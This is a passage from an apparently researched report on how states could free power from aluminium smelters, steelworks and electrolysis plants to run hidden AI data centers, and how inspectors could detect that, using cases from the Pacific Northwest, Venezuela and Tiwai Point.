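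EIA then tried to match the mines to the power plants listed in its form EIA-860, and succeeded for several mines but not others. This is to be expected, because the form doesn't cover customers who buy their power through the grid, as a mine at a former smelter usually does. Press articles and company reports had linked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania to mining, and EIA confirmed the link with its monthly generation data. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and they used a growing share of it on site.

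That pattern may be the most useful one for verification, because a power plant that suddenly runs harder while sending a smaller share of its output to the grid must be supplying something next door. If a data center replaced a smelter that had its own power plant, however, the plant's figures might barely change, because the smelter would already have been taking most of the output. A draft state report from 2025, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that 11 mining companies in New York used 7.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, of which 1.6 TWh came from generators at the mines. A count based only on deliveries from the grid would therefore miss about a fifth of the total.

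EIA also made a top-down estimate, starting with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's figure for the bitcoin network's worldwide electricity use, which the centre infers from the hardware that profit-seeking miners would run. EIA assumed that 38% of the activity was in the United States, a share last published for January 2022, and got a range of 25 to 91 TWh a year. The count of individual mines implied about 70 TWh, if they ran at 80% of capacity. That falls within the range, but the range is so wide that the agreement means little. The difference between the low and high estimates would power 18 smelters like the 414 MW example.

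Analysts can use public data to estimate the bitcoin network's total computing rate, and from that roughly how much electricity the world's miners use, without locating any mines. No comparable public data exists for AI, so a search for AI data centers has to go site by site.

EIA wanted better data and had the legal power to demand it from large energy users, so in January 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory monthly survey of miners. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive. EIA withdrew the survey on 1 March and, as of April 2026, had not tried again to survey miners. Data are also lacking because utilities often keep the electricity use of large mines in private contracts, according to Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington*.

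The count came about six years after the Massena mine opened and five years after US mining began to grow quickly. It also depended on news articles, company reports and letters to Congress, few of which a closed state would produce. Without them, analysts could use official statistics mainly to test a suspicion they already had.

### New reporting rules

US agencies have since moved towards counting computing loads directly. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys covering Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 data center operators. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey, starting in 2027, of every US data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses and acknowledges that no existing source measures data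 centers' energy use comprehensively. The notice does not specify whether companies must respond, and EIA would publish only totals, so outsiders would still learn nothing about individual sites.

Utilities may soon provide a second source. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed an act on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to an existing electricity survey. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States.

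Inspectors could compare the two sets of records. A data center that appeared in the utilities' register but not in the owners' returns might be an undeclared site. But the register's threshold is too high for the strictest proposals. A utility would not have to report a site drawing just under 50 MW, which could run about 32,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. That is more than three times the lower of the two proposed cluster caps.

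## The Pacific Northwest in 2001 and Venezuela in 2010: smelters shut to free power

Century and Alcoa closed their American smelters because making the metal was no longer profitable, and it took years for anyone to make full use of the grid connections again. A government that wanted the electricity would have no reason to wait. In 2001 a federal agency in the north-western United States paid smelters to stay shut so that it could supply its other customers. In December 2009 the Venezuelan government, short of water behind its largest dam, ordered two smelters it owned to shut down potlines. Neither case involved computing, but both show how quickly a public authority can free hundreds of megawatts, and what people outside the plants could learn about it.

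### Ten smelters on federal hydropower

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), part of the US Department of Energy, sells the output of 31 federal dams and one nuclear plant. From about 1940, aluminium companies built smelters in the Pacific Northwest to use this cheap, steady power, which BPA sold them directly instead of through a local utility. By the 1990s there were ten smelters: seven in Washington, two in Oregon and one in Montana. *Forecasting Electricity Demand Of The Region's Aluminum Plants*, a draft paper from the region's power planning council, puts their combined demand at full output at 3,145 MW. That could make up 15% of the region's electricity use, and is more than seven times the example smelter's 414 MW.

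The draft also lists each plant's capacity in tonnes, so it can be used to test the earlier formula for converting tonnage into megawatts. Together the ten plants could make 1.66 million tonnes a year, using about 16.6 MWh per tonne, well above the 14.5 assumed for an older plant. The smelter at The Dalles, Oregon, needed 167 MW to make 84,000 tonnes a year, while the formula gave only 139 MW for the same tonnage at Massena East. An analyst who knows only a very old smelter's tonnage could therefore underestimate its power demand by about a sixth.

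The companies had long let BPA cut a quarter of their supply in an emergency, much as the Tiwai Point smelter in New Zealand accepts brief power cuts under contract. But nobody had planned for the whole industry to stop at once.

### Eight days at Columbia Falls

In 2000 an electricity shortage in California pushed up prices along the whole West Coast. Three aluminium companies in the Pacific Northwest had contracts that let them resell BPA's power if they stopped making metal, according to *CFAC shuts down* (Hanners, 2018), part of a history of the Columbia Falls smelter in Montana. Managers at Columbia Falls reckoned they could afford about $30 per MWh, but by early December the wholesale price was $190 to $260.

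That winter, Kaiser Aluminum resold power meant for its plant near Spokane. Torvik reported in the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that Kaiser had paid BPA $22.40 per MWh for 190 MW and sold the power back to BPA for more than $500 per MWh. The sale brought in $52 million, about what 190 MW would earn in three weeks at that price.

On 18 January 2001 the company and BPA signed an agreement to shut the Columbia Falls smelter completely and resell the 171 MW in its contract. The company announced the closure on 22 January and said the last potlines would be off by the 26th. It was the plant's first complete shutdown since it opened in 1955. If a fifth of the power were set aside for cooling, 171 MW would run about 110,000 H100s, slightly more than the looser of the two proposed cluster caps.

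The last step took eight days. Managers had been weighing a shutdown since the previous summer and had already laid off half of their 585 workers when they announced it, so some potlines were probably already shut down. The power was useful at once only because BPA already owned lines to other customers who were short of it. "The power is just so much more valuable than the metal," the general manager told reporters. He expected to have about $60 million left after paying BPA at least $60 million, the workers' wages for a year and the costs of closing and restarting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Aluminum makers' business plan* reports that the company expected $120 million, which may be the total before wages and other costs.

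### The buyouts

From October 2001, BPA had contracts to deliver far more power than its dams could reliably produce. The Columbia River was carrying about half its normal volume of water, and BPA expected to pay $200 to $300 per MWh for any power it had to buy. According to BPA's *Annual Report for 2001*, the agency was facing a rate increase of about 250%. BPA asked all its customers to use 5 to 10% less power, and asked the smelters to stay shut for up to two years.

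The smelters agreed one by one. In March 2001 the prospective owner of the Longview smelter, in Washington, gave up 420 MW for less than half the market price, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back 420 Mw from smelter* (2001). The price was that low because Longview's contract did not allow it to resell power. Alcoa made a similar deal for 400 MW at Ferndale the same month. Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back power from another aluminum company* (2001) describes a second agreement with Columbia Falls in May, which released 167 MW at $15 to $20 per MWh until September 2002 and 100 MW for a year after that. In June the owner of the smelter at The Dalles accepted $20 per MWh, according to GlobeSt's *Smelter owner agrees to stay offline* (2001). Each of these deals covered the wages of the idled workers.

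By 26 June, according to BPA (2001), the agency had secured an average reduction of 1,158 MW for the six months from October 2001, against a goal of 1,200 MW. The reductions came from its direct industrial customers, nearly all of them smelters. The average over twelve months was 934 MW. Although the federal agency had to bargain with each owner, it secured more than a gigawatt in a little over five months.

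That figure is the power BPA no longer had to deliver, which differs from the drop in the smelters' consumption. Since 1996 BPA had supplied only about 60% of their full requirement, and high prices had stopped some of them before BPA offered anything. A BPA spokesman admitted that Columbia Falls would have had to shut anyway, because its power bill would have been "astronomical". The payments kept workers paid and closed smelters shut, which removed the risk that the owners would restart and demand their contracted supply. By the summer of 2001, all ten smelters were shut or barely running, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history of the industry.

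The total cost of the buybacks is public, though not the smelters' share. GAO's *Bonneville Power Administration* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives about $450 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2001 and $370 million for the next. Most of this went to investor-owned utilities and direct industrial customers. Buying back 934 MW for a year at $20 per MWh would cost about $164 million, so the smelters probably received well under half of the first year's payments.

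BPA was proud that rates rose by 46% instead of 250%. It estimated that the difference saved 25,000 jobs, though it had an incentive to give a high figure. In hindsight, it may have bought more power than it needed. Wholesale prices soon returned to normal, and Marsh's *Northwest in excess* found that the region was left with bankrupt aluminium producers and surplus power that was hard to sell.

### Few smelters came back

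The owners and BPA had described the closures as temporary, and Columbia Falls planned to restart at half capacity in January 2002. But aluminium prices stayed low, and BPA offered power at higher prices after the crisis. By 2006, six of the ten smelters had closed and were unlikely to reopen, according to *Regional Employment and Economic Impact Study* (Beyers, O’Carroll and Sorensen, 2006), which BPA commissioned. Of the other four, Columbia Falls and Ferndale were each running one potline, Goldendale was idle, and Wenatchee had enough power from a local utility to run two. At most three smelters were therefore working five years after the crisis, none at full capacity.

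Ferndale was the last smelter to close. BPA (2024) dates its closure to 2019, although according to the Council's history, Alcoa idled it in 2016. BPA's only remaining direct industrial customer is a paper mill.

The shutdowns had little effect on the price of aluminium. The ten smelters had 6 to 7% of the world's capacity, and the manager at Columbia Falls expected the lost output to push prices up. About a year later, the planning council still described prices as depressed in a draft. If the loss of a whole region's smelters did not visibly move the world price, nobody could detect the closure of a single plant from the price.

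### The Dalles: a smelter and a data center in one town

The Dalles resembles Hawesville, but its data center stands across the street from the old smelter site, not on it, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Google The Dalles Data Center, Oregon*. Harvey Aluminum built the smelter in 1958, and at its peak it employed one in eight of the city's adults. It closed for good in 2000, according to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?* Google opened the data center in 2006, the first it had built for itself outside Silicon Valley.

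Google almost certainly did not take over the smelter's electricity supply. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 bars BPA from selling directly to new industrial customers, so the smelter's place in BPA's contracts could not pass to Google, whose data center opened in 2006. BPA says that the electricity its industrial customers once used now goes mainly to consumer-owned utilities. GAO found that by 2004 these utilities already needed about as much electricity as the federal dams could reliably supply. Google may still use electricity from the same dams if it buys from one of these utilities, but it would then share that supply with every household on the system. Google says it chose the town for its energy infrastructure, land and workforce.

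The Dalles is more useful as an example of how little an open society may learn about a data center. In Willamette Week's *Welcome to Googleville*, a local man who refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement says that port, city, county and power officials and more than a dozen others had signed one. The newspaper adds that Google would not reveal its energy use.

Outsiders could gauge the site's growth from its water use. Google used 12% of the town's water in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The town had gained only about 1,700 people in 15 years, so population growth could not explain the rise. Water use would not indicate the size of a campus with closed-loop cooling, like the one at Hawesville. Satellite images give a more direct estimate. Epoch AI's *Google The Dalles* (2026) infers from the cooling equipment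 and other evidence that the computers now draw about 154 MW. With a fifth added for cooling, the site takes about 185 MW, slightly more than the old smelter across the road did.

### Venezuela orders its potlines shut

Venezuela's heavy industry sits in the Guayana region in the south-east, near the Guri dam, which supplied about 70% of the country's electricity. The state owned both aluminium smelters there, Alcasa and Venalum, and had taken control of the steelworks, Sidor, in 2008. A drought then lowered the dam's reservoir. Venezuelanalysis' *Labor Leaders of Venezuela’s Heavy Industries Respond to Electricity-Saving Measures* (2010) reports that the water had fallen an average of 9 centimetres a day since September, and that national electricity consumption had grown by more than 40% over the previous ten years.

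Just before Christmas 2009, the government published an order in the Official Gazette that required companies drawing more than 5 MW to use 20% less than in the previous year or pay heavy fines. It went further at its own plants, shutting down 400 cells, or pots, at Venalum and 200 at Alcasa, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Big Blackout of the Venezuelan Aluminium Industry* (2019). The minister for basic industries, Rodolfo Sanz, said on television that the country would save about 558 MW.

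That total includes steel, though it is often taken as the power freed by the smelters alone. SteelOrbis' *Venezuela to decrease steel output due to energy shortage* reports that Sidor would close two furnaces to save about 200 MW. The potlines account for the other 358 MW or so.

The state had no contracts to negotiate and no owners to compensate. MercoPress (2010) reported on 13 January that several lines at Alcasa and Venalum and two units at Sidor had halted in December, which would be within about nine days of the announcement. The evidence is weaker than for Columbia Falls, because SMM's *Venezuela aluminum cuts shrugged off as supply leads demand*, from the same month, describes the Venalum cut as one the state holding company had said it would make. A few weeks is a safer estimate for the whole program.

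Cutting the smelters' electricity use saved water behind the dam for later rather than supplying a new user, and the country remained short of electricity. Petroleum Economist's *Deepening power-supply crisis threatens the Venezuelan economy* (2010) reported in March that rolling blackouts continued outside the capital. The reservoir stood at about 258 metres above sea level, and operators would have to start shutting down turbines if it fell to 240.

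### Could outsiders check the 358 megawatts?

Sanz had reasons to exaggerate the saving. Anyone with the plants' published capacities could test his figure, however, and it holds up fairly well.

Venalum could make 430,000 tonnes a year, and SMM reports that the state planned to cut its output by 40%, or 172,000 tonnes. Alcasa's loss is harder to establish because its oldest cells were smaller than the rest. It could make 210,000 tonnes a year before the order. CVG Alcasa's annual report gives its 2011 output as 70,331 tonnes, or 41% of capacity, which implies that its capacity had fallen to about 172,000 tonnes. The difference of about 38,000 tonnes was presumably the capacity of the two potlines it had dismantled. Together the two smelters lost about 210,000 tonnes of annual capacity, which would have used about 348 MW at 14.5 MWh per tonne. If the cells were as inefficient as those in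 the Pacific Northwest, the saving would have been nearer 400 MW.

The calculation assumes that all the cells were running when the order came, but some may not have been. A leaked cable, U.S. Embassy in Caracas' *Venezuela's Guayana Region* (2010), written within days of the closures, describes the region's state-owned industries as deteriorating rapidly. Sidor's output had fallen by 28% between 2007 and 2009 even as its workforce grew, and the embassy had heard of similar problems in aluminium. Caracas Chronicles argues that President Hugo Chávez blamed the drought to hide years of mismanagement. If mismanagement had already idled some of the cells, the closures freed less than 358 MW.

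### What the unions and the companies let slip

In July 2010 a union official told the news service BNamericas that only 231 of Alcasa's 684 cells were working, and that the plant was making about 250 tonnes a day, down from the 580 it had once made. He blamed both the power cuts and a lack of investment, according to Federasur Portugal's repost of the story, *Venezuelan state aluminum reducer Alcasa is producing about 250t/d* (2010).

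The union official's rate of 250 tonnes a day is about 91,000 tonnes a year. According to Alcasa's report for 2011, output had fallen by 25,096 tonnes from the year before, which puts 2010 at about 95,400 tonnes. The two figures differ by less than 5%, so a single well-placed worker was as good a source on output as the official report, and he spoke long before it was published.

The state had ordered 200 cells shut at Alcasa, but other problems had brought the number shut down to 453 by July. The fall in output from 580 to 250 tonnes a day would have cut the smelter's power draw by about 200 MW, roughly three times what the two dismantled lines can account for. An outsider who saw only the drop in output would not have known how much of it the government had ordered.

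Sidor's managers were less forthcoming. In SteelOrbis' *Sidor* (2010), its chief executive said in May that the steelworks was operating, with only short, planned stops on production lines to stay within a 300 MW limit. Three months later the company acknowledged that the limit had held steelmaking to 35% of capacity in the first half of the year. SteelOrbis' *Production nearly doubles at Sidor after Venezuela loosens restrictions on energy usage* (2010) reports that output recovered to 62% of capacity in July. Sidor expected to make 1.6 million tonnes in 2010, less than half of the 3.57 million that SteelOrbis' *Sidor's crude steel output falls 17 percent in 2008* (2009) reports for 2008.

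Even these figures are not quite consistent. A plant with a capacity of 4.5 million tonnes would make about 2.2 million tonnes, not 1.6 million, if it ran at 35% for six months and 62% for the next six. Either the company was using a different capacity or it expected more cuts. An analyst could have seen from its production figures that output had collapsed, but could not have used them to account for a missing 100 MW.

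Metal traders paid little attention. SMM reports that aluminium had risen 2% in London since the announcement, while copper had gained 6.9%. One trader thought the world had plenty of spare supply.

### Lines that stayed dead

Alcasa immediately began dismantling its two lines, so they could never restart. It is unclear how many of Venalum's 400 closed cells restarted, but the smelter did not recover. Light Metal Age describes about 15 years of falling output, until only 59 cells were working in March 2019. A week-long national blackout then froze them. Argus' *Venezuela’s degraded bauxite, alumina ops halted* reports that 71 of the two smelters' 1,301 cells were working before the same blackouts destroyed all 71. By 2021 Venalum had restarted about a fifth of its plant.

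In 2019, alumina from the state refinery, Bauxilum, piled up in its storage sheds because neither of the closed smelters could use it and its quality was too low to export. Inspectors who could not enter a smelter might therefore be able to tell that it had closed by looking for unused alumina at the refinery that supplies it.

### Contract and decree compared

The table sets the two cases side by side. The Venezuelan megawatts rest on the minister's figures.

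| | Pacific Northwest, 2001 | Venezuela, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| How the authority stopped the smelters | Contracts with private owners, at about $20 per MWh, part of it for wages | Orders to state companies |
| Power released | 171 MW at Columbia Falls; 1,158 MW across all direct industrial customers | About 358 MW from potlines and 200 MW from steel furnaces |
| Time taken | Eight days at Columbia Falls; just over five months for the whole program | From nine days to a few weeks |
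| Evidence within a month | Company announcements, contract terms, interviews with workers | Official Gazette, television, press reports, union statements |
| Best evidence later | BPA's accounts and GAO's audit | Cell counts from the union, Alcasa's annual report |
| Plants afterwards | At most three of ten running in part by 2006 | Two lines dismantled; the last working cells lost in March 2019; about a fifth of Venalum restarted by 2021 |

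The Venezuelan government avoided months of bargaining by issuing a decree. Any state that owns its smelters or can order them closed, as Chinese authorities have done, could avoid it too. The decree made much less difference to the shutdown itself, because a potline could be off within days of a firm decision, whether it was reached by decree or by bargaining.

The difference in visibility is smaller than it looks. Both authorities wanted the public to know about the closures, BPA to show that it was holding down rates and the Venezuelan government to show that it was dealing with the shortage. A state hiding a data center would have no such motive, so the evidence in the table's first row would mostly disappear. The workers would probably still know. In these closures, hundreds of them knew within hours which cells were cold, and one at Alcasa gave a reporter the exact number.

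The speed of a shutdown matters more for the timing of inspections. If a state built the data halls while the smelter was still running, an inspector who waited for the smelter to stop would have perhaps a week's warning, while one who watched for construction would have more than a year.

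## Tiwai Point in New Zealand: cutting a smelter's power without closing it

The Tiwai Point smelter, in the far south of New Zealand, cut its electricity use by more than a third in the winter of 2024 and returned to full load about a year later. By contrast, few of the smelters that shut in the Pacific Northwest ever reopened, and Venezuela's never regained their lost output. Tiwai Point's owner, New Zealand Aluminium Smelters (NZAS), was then a joint venture controlled by the mining company Rio Tinto. NZAS had sold its electricity suppliers the right to cut its power, under contracts that fix the size, speed and length of each cut. These terms are a good guide to how much electricity a working smelter can release, and for how long, if its owner wants to use the cells again afterwards.

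### Why a cell freezes

A cell at Tiwai Point draws a little under 1 MW. About half of the energy splits the alumina, and the rest becomes heat, which escapes through the steel shell and the crust on top. Without current, the bath begins to freeze within hours, from the walls inwards. Solid bath barely conducts electricity, so switching the current back on cannot restart a frozen cell. Workers have to dig out the solid bath and metal, repair any lining that cracked as it cooled, and heat the cell again.

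A planned shutdown does less damage than a blackout like the one in Venezuela in 2019. Crews can drain the metal first and take cells out one at a time, bypassing each so that the current still reaches the others. Restarting is just as gradual. Gray reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that NZAS was restarting a line of 206 cells, about a third of the plant's production, at one cell a day.

A smelter can tolerate short interruptions if they are small. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS sign peak demand response agreement for winter 2024* announced cuts of up to 20 MW, or 3.5% of the smelter's load, during the hours of highest demand. The cuts were limited to four half-hours a day and 20 half-hours a fortnight. Larger or longer cuts need days of preparation.

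### Four sizes of cut

Meridian, a mostly state-owned company that generates electricity from dams and wind farms, signed new 20-year contracts with NZAS in May 2024. The contracts provide 377 MW from 2025 and give Meridian four options to cut the smelter's use. Meridian buys three quarters of each cut, and another generator, Contact Energy, buys the rest. The terms in the table come from Meridian Energy's *2025 Annual Results Presentation* (2025). The last column assumes 1.3 kW per H100 plus a fifth for cooling, as before.

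| Cut | Notice (working days) | Days to reach it | Days it can last | Days to return | Limit on calls | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 3 | 5 | 10–150 | 15 | 4 in 12 months | 16,000 |
| 50 MW | 3 | 10 | 15–145 | 30 | 2 in 18 months | 32,000 |
| 100 MW | 3 | 18 | 22–137 | 100 | 8 in 20 years | 64,000 |
| 185 MW | 5 | 25 | 30–75 | 200 | 4 in 20 years | 119,000 |

Reversing a cut takes longer than making it. A 185 MW cut is about seven times as large as a 25 MW cut but takes thirteen times as long to reverse. After a 185 MW cut has ended and the cells are running again, Meridian must wait a year before it can call for 100 or 185 MW again.

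Meridian Energy's *Demand Response Agreement* (2024), published with the dollar amounts blacked out, sets a daily schedule for restoring the smelter's power after each cut. After the largest cut, the schedule restores about 1.2 MW a day for 145 days, then the last 15 MW over another 55 days. Over those 200 days the smelter would use about 356 gigawatt-hours (GWh) less than normal. Holding the full 185 MW cut for 75 days would free slightly less, 333 GWh, so over half of the electricity from the largest cut would come in amounts that change every day.

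### The dry winter of 2024

Meridian's lakes hold at most 16 weeks of water. From May to mid-August 2024 they received 64% of their normal inflow, while New Zealand's gas production, the usual backup, was falling. The smelter normally draws 572 MW, according to *The Tiwai Point smelter demand response in winter 2024* by the Electricity Authority, the country's electricity regulator. Meridian called for a 50 MW cut from 22 June under an older agreement.

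On 21 July Meridian called the 185 MW option. Meridian Energy's *Meridian issues new demand response exercise notice to NZAS* (2024) set out the timetable: the smelter would start reducing further on 30 July and reach the full cut on 19 August, 29 days after the call. The lakes were still low by then, and NZAS agreed to cut 20 MW more than the contract required. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS agree further 20MW reduction* (2024) dates the full 205 MW reduction, 36% of the smelter's load, from 23 August to 10 September.

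The drought then ended abruptly, and the cut was due to finish on 24 September. NZAS expected all its cells back by 12 April 2025, 200 days later. But a second drought came in early 2025, with inflows at 57% of average from January to April. NZAS held the remaining reduction at about 25 MW in late February and then increased it again. Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS agree 50MW reduction for winter 2025* (2025) describes a planned 50 MW cut from 10 March to 31 August, with 86 days to recover. After rain in the autumn, the companies agreed to begin the recovery on 16 June and finish by 11 August, according to Meridian Energy's *Meridian and NZAS agree to shorten current demand response* (2025).

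They missed that date by about two weeks. In Meridian Energy's *Transcript Annual Results 2025* (2025), the chief executive told investors on 27 August that the smelter would be back at full load later that week. It had run below normal for more than 14 months, although the full contracted cut of 185 MW had lasted only 37 days.

The two larger options became available again on 12 April 2026, but Meridian had little need for them as winter approached. Its lakes held 40% more water than a year earlier, and the smelter drew an average of 575 MW in March, according to Finance News Network's *Meridian Energy Reports Strong March Quarter with Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

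### What the power cost

Meridian paid NZ$152 million for demand response in the year to June 2025. The announced schedules imply that the smelter used about 760 GWh less than normal that year. If Meridian's share of this reduction was three quarters, it paid roughly NZ$265 per MWh, more than the average of NZ$204 it paid for the electricity it supplied to wholesale customers. BPA paid its smelters only about US$20 per MWh in 2001, but many of those plants could not have afforded to run anyway.

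Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 MWh, so 760 GWh would have made about 51,000 tonnes. Rio Tinto said in November 2026 that 30,000 tonnes was worth about NZ$100 million, and at that price the lost metal would be worth about NZ$170 million. If Contact paid at the same rate as Meridian, NZAS received about NZ$200 million in all. NZAS also saved the cost of the alumina and electricity it did not use, so the payments probably covered much more than lost profit. The rest presumably paid for the restart and its risks. Blenkiron, who ran the smelter, told Gray that having a third of the plant out of action was "not costless" and "definitely not riskless".

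### Three checks on the public figures

New Zealand publishes enough data for an outsider to test whether the cuts happened as announced. The Electricity Authority estimated that the smelter saved 330 GWh between 10 June and 30 September 2024, and published a chart of its daily use. Adding up the reductions in the contracts and notices gives about 315 GWh, within 5% of that estimate. Meridian reported that the smelter's average load in March 2025 was 524 MW, close to the 526 MW implied by the agreement for that month.

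The third check, on metal output, works less well. Argus Media's *Rio Tinto Al output cut lifts New Zealand power supply* (2025) reports that Rio Tinto produced 257,000 tonnes in the year to June 2025, at a plant with a capacity of 335,000. The smelter's electricity use should have yielded about 284,000 tonnes. Making the missing 27,000 tonnes would have taken about 400 GWh, an average of 46 MW over the year. An inspector who found such a gap at a suspect smelter might reasonably ask whether something else was using the power.

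The discrepancy probably has an innocent explanation. Rio Tinto owned 79% of NZAS when the contracts were signed, so its figure may leave out a partner's share of the metal for part of the year. Restarted cells also use electricity for a while before they work efficiently. But the discrepancy is enough electricity to run about 29,000 H100s, and it appeared at a plant with nothing to hide, whose owners and suppliers publish far more than most.

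Sales figures can be even more misleading. Argus Media also reports that the smelter's share of Meridian's generation fell from 37% to 24%. Meridian's sales to NZAS fell by 1,883 GWh, about two and a half times the real cut. Most of the difference came from a change of supplier. The Electricity Authority's *Clearance application* (2024) shows Meridian's contract falling to 472 MW in July 2024 and 377 MW in January 2025, as other generators took over part of the supply.

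Outsiders learned about the cuts mainly because of the rules that apply to Meridian. The agreement requires both companies to keep its terms secret, except for the notices themselves and anything they must disclose under the law or stock exchange rules. New Zealand also has special rules that let the regulator see electricity contracts of 150 MW or more. To be approved, such a contract must leave the buyer free to resell electricity it doesn't use. NZAS could therefore lawfully sell its spare power to a data center, though a separate contract for 50 MW would fall below the threshold.

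Payment depends on the smelter's own meter. For every half-hour of a cut, Meridian compares the smelter's electricity use with its average over the 14 days before any cut began. Inspectors could make the same comparison at any smelter that let them read its meter.

### The same cut in a larger system

The smelter uses about 13% of New Zealand's electricity, according to AlCircle's *Power supply challenges lead to back-to-back production cuts at Tiwai aluminium smelter*. That implies an average national demand of about 4,400 MW, so the 185 MW option equals 4.2% of demand. Blenkiron put the share at 4%.

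Even so, the cut would have been hard to detect from national demand data alone. It deepened by about 7 MW a day between 30 July and 19 August, while winter demand varies by far more than that within a single day. An analyst would need the smelter's own readings to distinguish the cut from the effects of weather.

China uses roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 1,140 GW. A cut of 185 MW would be about 0.016% of that. If Chinese demand grows by 5% a year, it rises by 185 MW in little more than a day. Even the whole Tiwai Point smelter would account for only 0.05%. A cut of either size would not be visible in China's national totals, so analysts would need figures for the plant itself or at least its local grid.

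### Power for a cluster that runs without pause

A large training run needs constant power for weeks or months. The largest steady cut NZAS agreed to was 185 MW for 75 days, which would free enough power for about 119,000 H100s. Training at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. They would pass the proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP within three days but finish well short of 10^27 FLOP.

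After the 75 days, the cluster's operator would have to switch off about 600 chips a day on average as the smelter restarted its cells. Even if the chips used every megawatt-hour freed over the 300 days, including the ramps at both ends, they would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in total. The 50 MW option would hold steady for longer, at 145 days, but supports only 32,000 H100s, which is still above the lower of the two proposed cluster caps.

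These limits apply only because NZAS wants to use its cells again. The smelter's fourth, smaller potline has been idle since April 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for metal. Rio Tinto plans to restart it between October and December 2027, with a 50 MW contract that falls to 25 MW in winter. By then the line will have been idle for seven and a half years, while the other three kept making metal, apart from the cuts of 2024 and 2025. A state willing to leave a line idle could use its power to run a cluster of 32,000 H100s for just as long, while the plant kept operating as a smelter and receiving regular deliveries of alumina.

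Dividing a smelter's electricity use by its output would expose a large diversion. Tiwai Point normally uses about 15 MWh per tonne. If it still drew 572 MW but sent 185 MW of that to computers, it would appear to use 22 MWh per tonne, far more than any commercial smelter. With 50 MW diverted, the figure would be 16.4, slightly below the 16.6 average of the old smelters in the Pacific Northwest. An inspector could not tell a hidden cluster of that size from an inefficient plant without going inside and counting the cells.

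## Steelworks and electrolysis plants: Iran's power cuts and the Teesside site

A state that wanted electricity for a secret data center could close other heavy users of power besides aluminium smelters, such as steel mills, zinc refineries, chlorine plants and large plants that make hydrogen from water. However, a typical plant in any of these industries would free much less power than a smelter, and a steel mill's power supply is a poor match for a data center. Iran has ordered deep power cuts at its steel mills while unlicensed bitcoin mines were running on the same grid. Developers plan to build a large data center on the site of a closed steelworks in north-east England.

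### Arc furnaces and their bursts of power

Steelmakers mostly use one of two methods. A blast furnace uses coke, a fuel made by baking coal, to strip the oxygen from iron ore, and a separate furnace then turns the iron into steel. An electric arc furnace melts scrap, or iron that has already lost its oxygen, with an arc between carbon electrodes and the metal. *Energy use in the steel industry*, from the producers' association worldsteel, puts electricity at 50 to 70% of the energy used to make steel from scrap in an arc furnace, and 10 to 15% of the energy used to make it with a blast furnace.

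Heating and melting a tonne of steel takes a little under 400 kWh. An arc furnace loses some heat and gains some from gas burners and oxygen, so 450 kWh per tonne is a reasonable estimate for the furnace alone. By the formula used earlier for smelters, the furnaces at a mill that makes 1 million tonnes a year would draw 51 MW on average.

The furnace draws that power unevenly because it melts steel in batches of about an hour each. Workers switch the arc off to pour out the steel and load more scrap. While the arc is on, the current swings as the scrap collapses. If the furnace ran for 80% of the year, with the arc on for 70% of that time, it would draw about 92 MW while melting, close to the 100 MW that Venezuela expected to save for each furnace it closed at Sidor.

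A data center could not simply take over this supply. If it drew a constant 51 MW, the mill's average, the meter would show a flat load instead of a jagged one. If it drew a constant 92 MW, it would use almost twice as much electricity as the mill did, and power stations would have to generate the extra. A smelter's load is already flat, so a data center replacing one would avoid both problems.

### Blast furnaces and their own gas

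Closing a steelworks with blast furnaces would probably free even less power. Steelmaking used an average of 20.95 gigajoules of energy per tonne in 2024 across all methods, according to worldsteel. If 10 to 15% of that were electricity, the works would use 580 to 870 kWh per tonne, or 66 to 100 MW for a million tonnes a year. The real figure could be less than half of this, because energy statistics often count the fuel burned in a power station instead of the electricity it generates.

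The works also makes much of its own electricity. Coke ovens and blast furnaces give off flammable gases, which steelmakers burn for heat and to generate electricity. According to worldsteel, these gases typically meet more than 60% of a steel plant's energy needs. When the blast furnaces close, the works' power station loses this fuel and can't run unless the owner finds another. The closure therefore frees only the electricity the works had been buying from the grid.

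### Chlorine, zinc and hydrogen

Plants that use electrolysis, as smelters do, are a better match. A chlorine plant passes direct current through brine to make chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda, an alkali used in many industries. The same current makes about 1.1 tonnes of caustic soda for each tonne of chlorine. EU Taxonomy App's *Manufacture of Chlorine*, an unofficial guide to European Union rules on green investment, gives 2,790 kWh per tonne of chlorine as the limit for modern plants. Older plants probably use more.

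*Our industry*, from the European chlorine producers' association Euro Chlor, lists 60 plants with a combined capacity of 11 million tonnes of chlorine a year. An average plant would therefore make about 183,000 tonnes a year and draw 58 MW at full output. European plants ran at only 68% of capacity in January 2026, which suggests an average draw of about 40 MW per plant. Closing a chlorine plant would also affect its neighbours, because chlorine is dangerous to transport and often goes by pipe to a chemical plant next door.

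Zinc takes less electricity than aluminium because each atom needs two electrons instead of three and weighs more than twice as much. The minimum charge is 820 ampere-hours per kilogram. At about 3.3 volts, with 90% of the current depositing zinc, a refinery needs roughly 3.0 MWh per tonne, plus a smaller amount for pumps and other equipment. A refinery making 250,000 tonnes a year would draw 86 MW for electrolysis, about a fifth of what the example smelter needs for the same tonnage.

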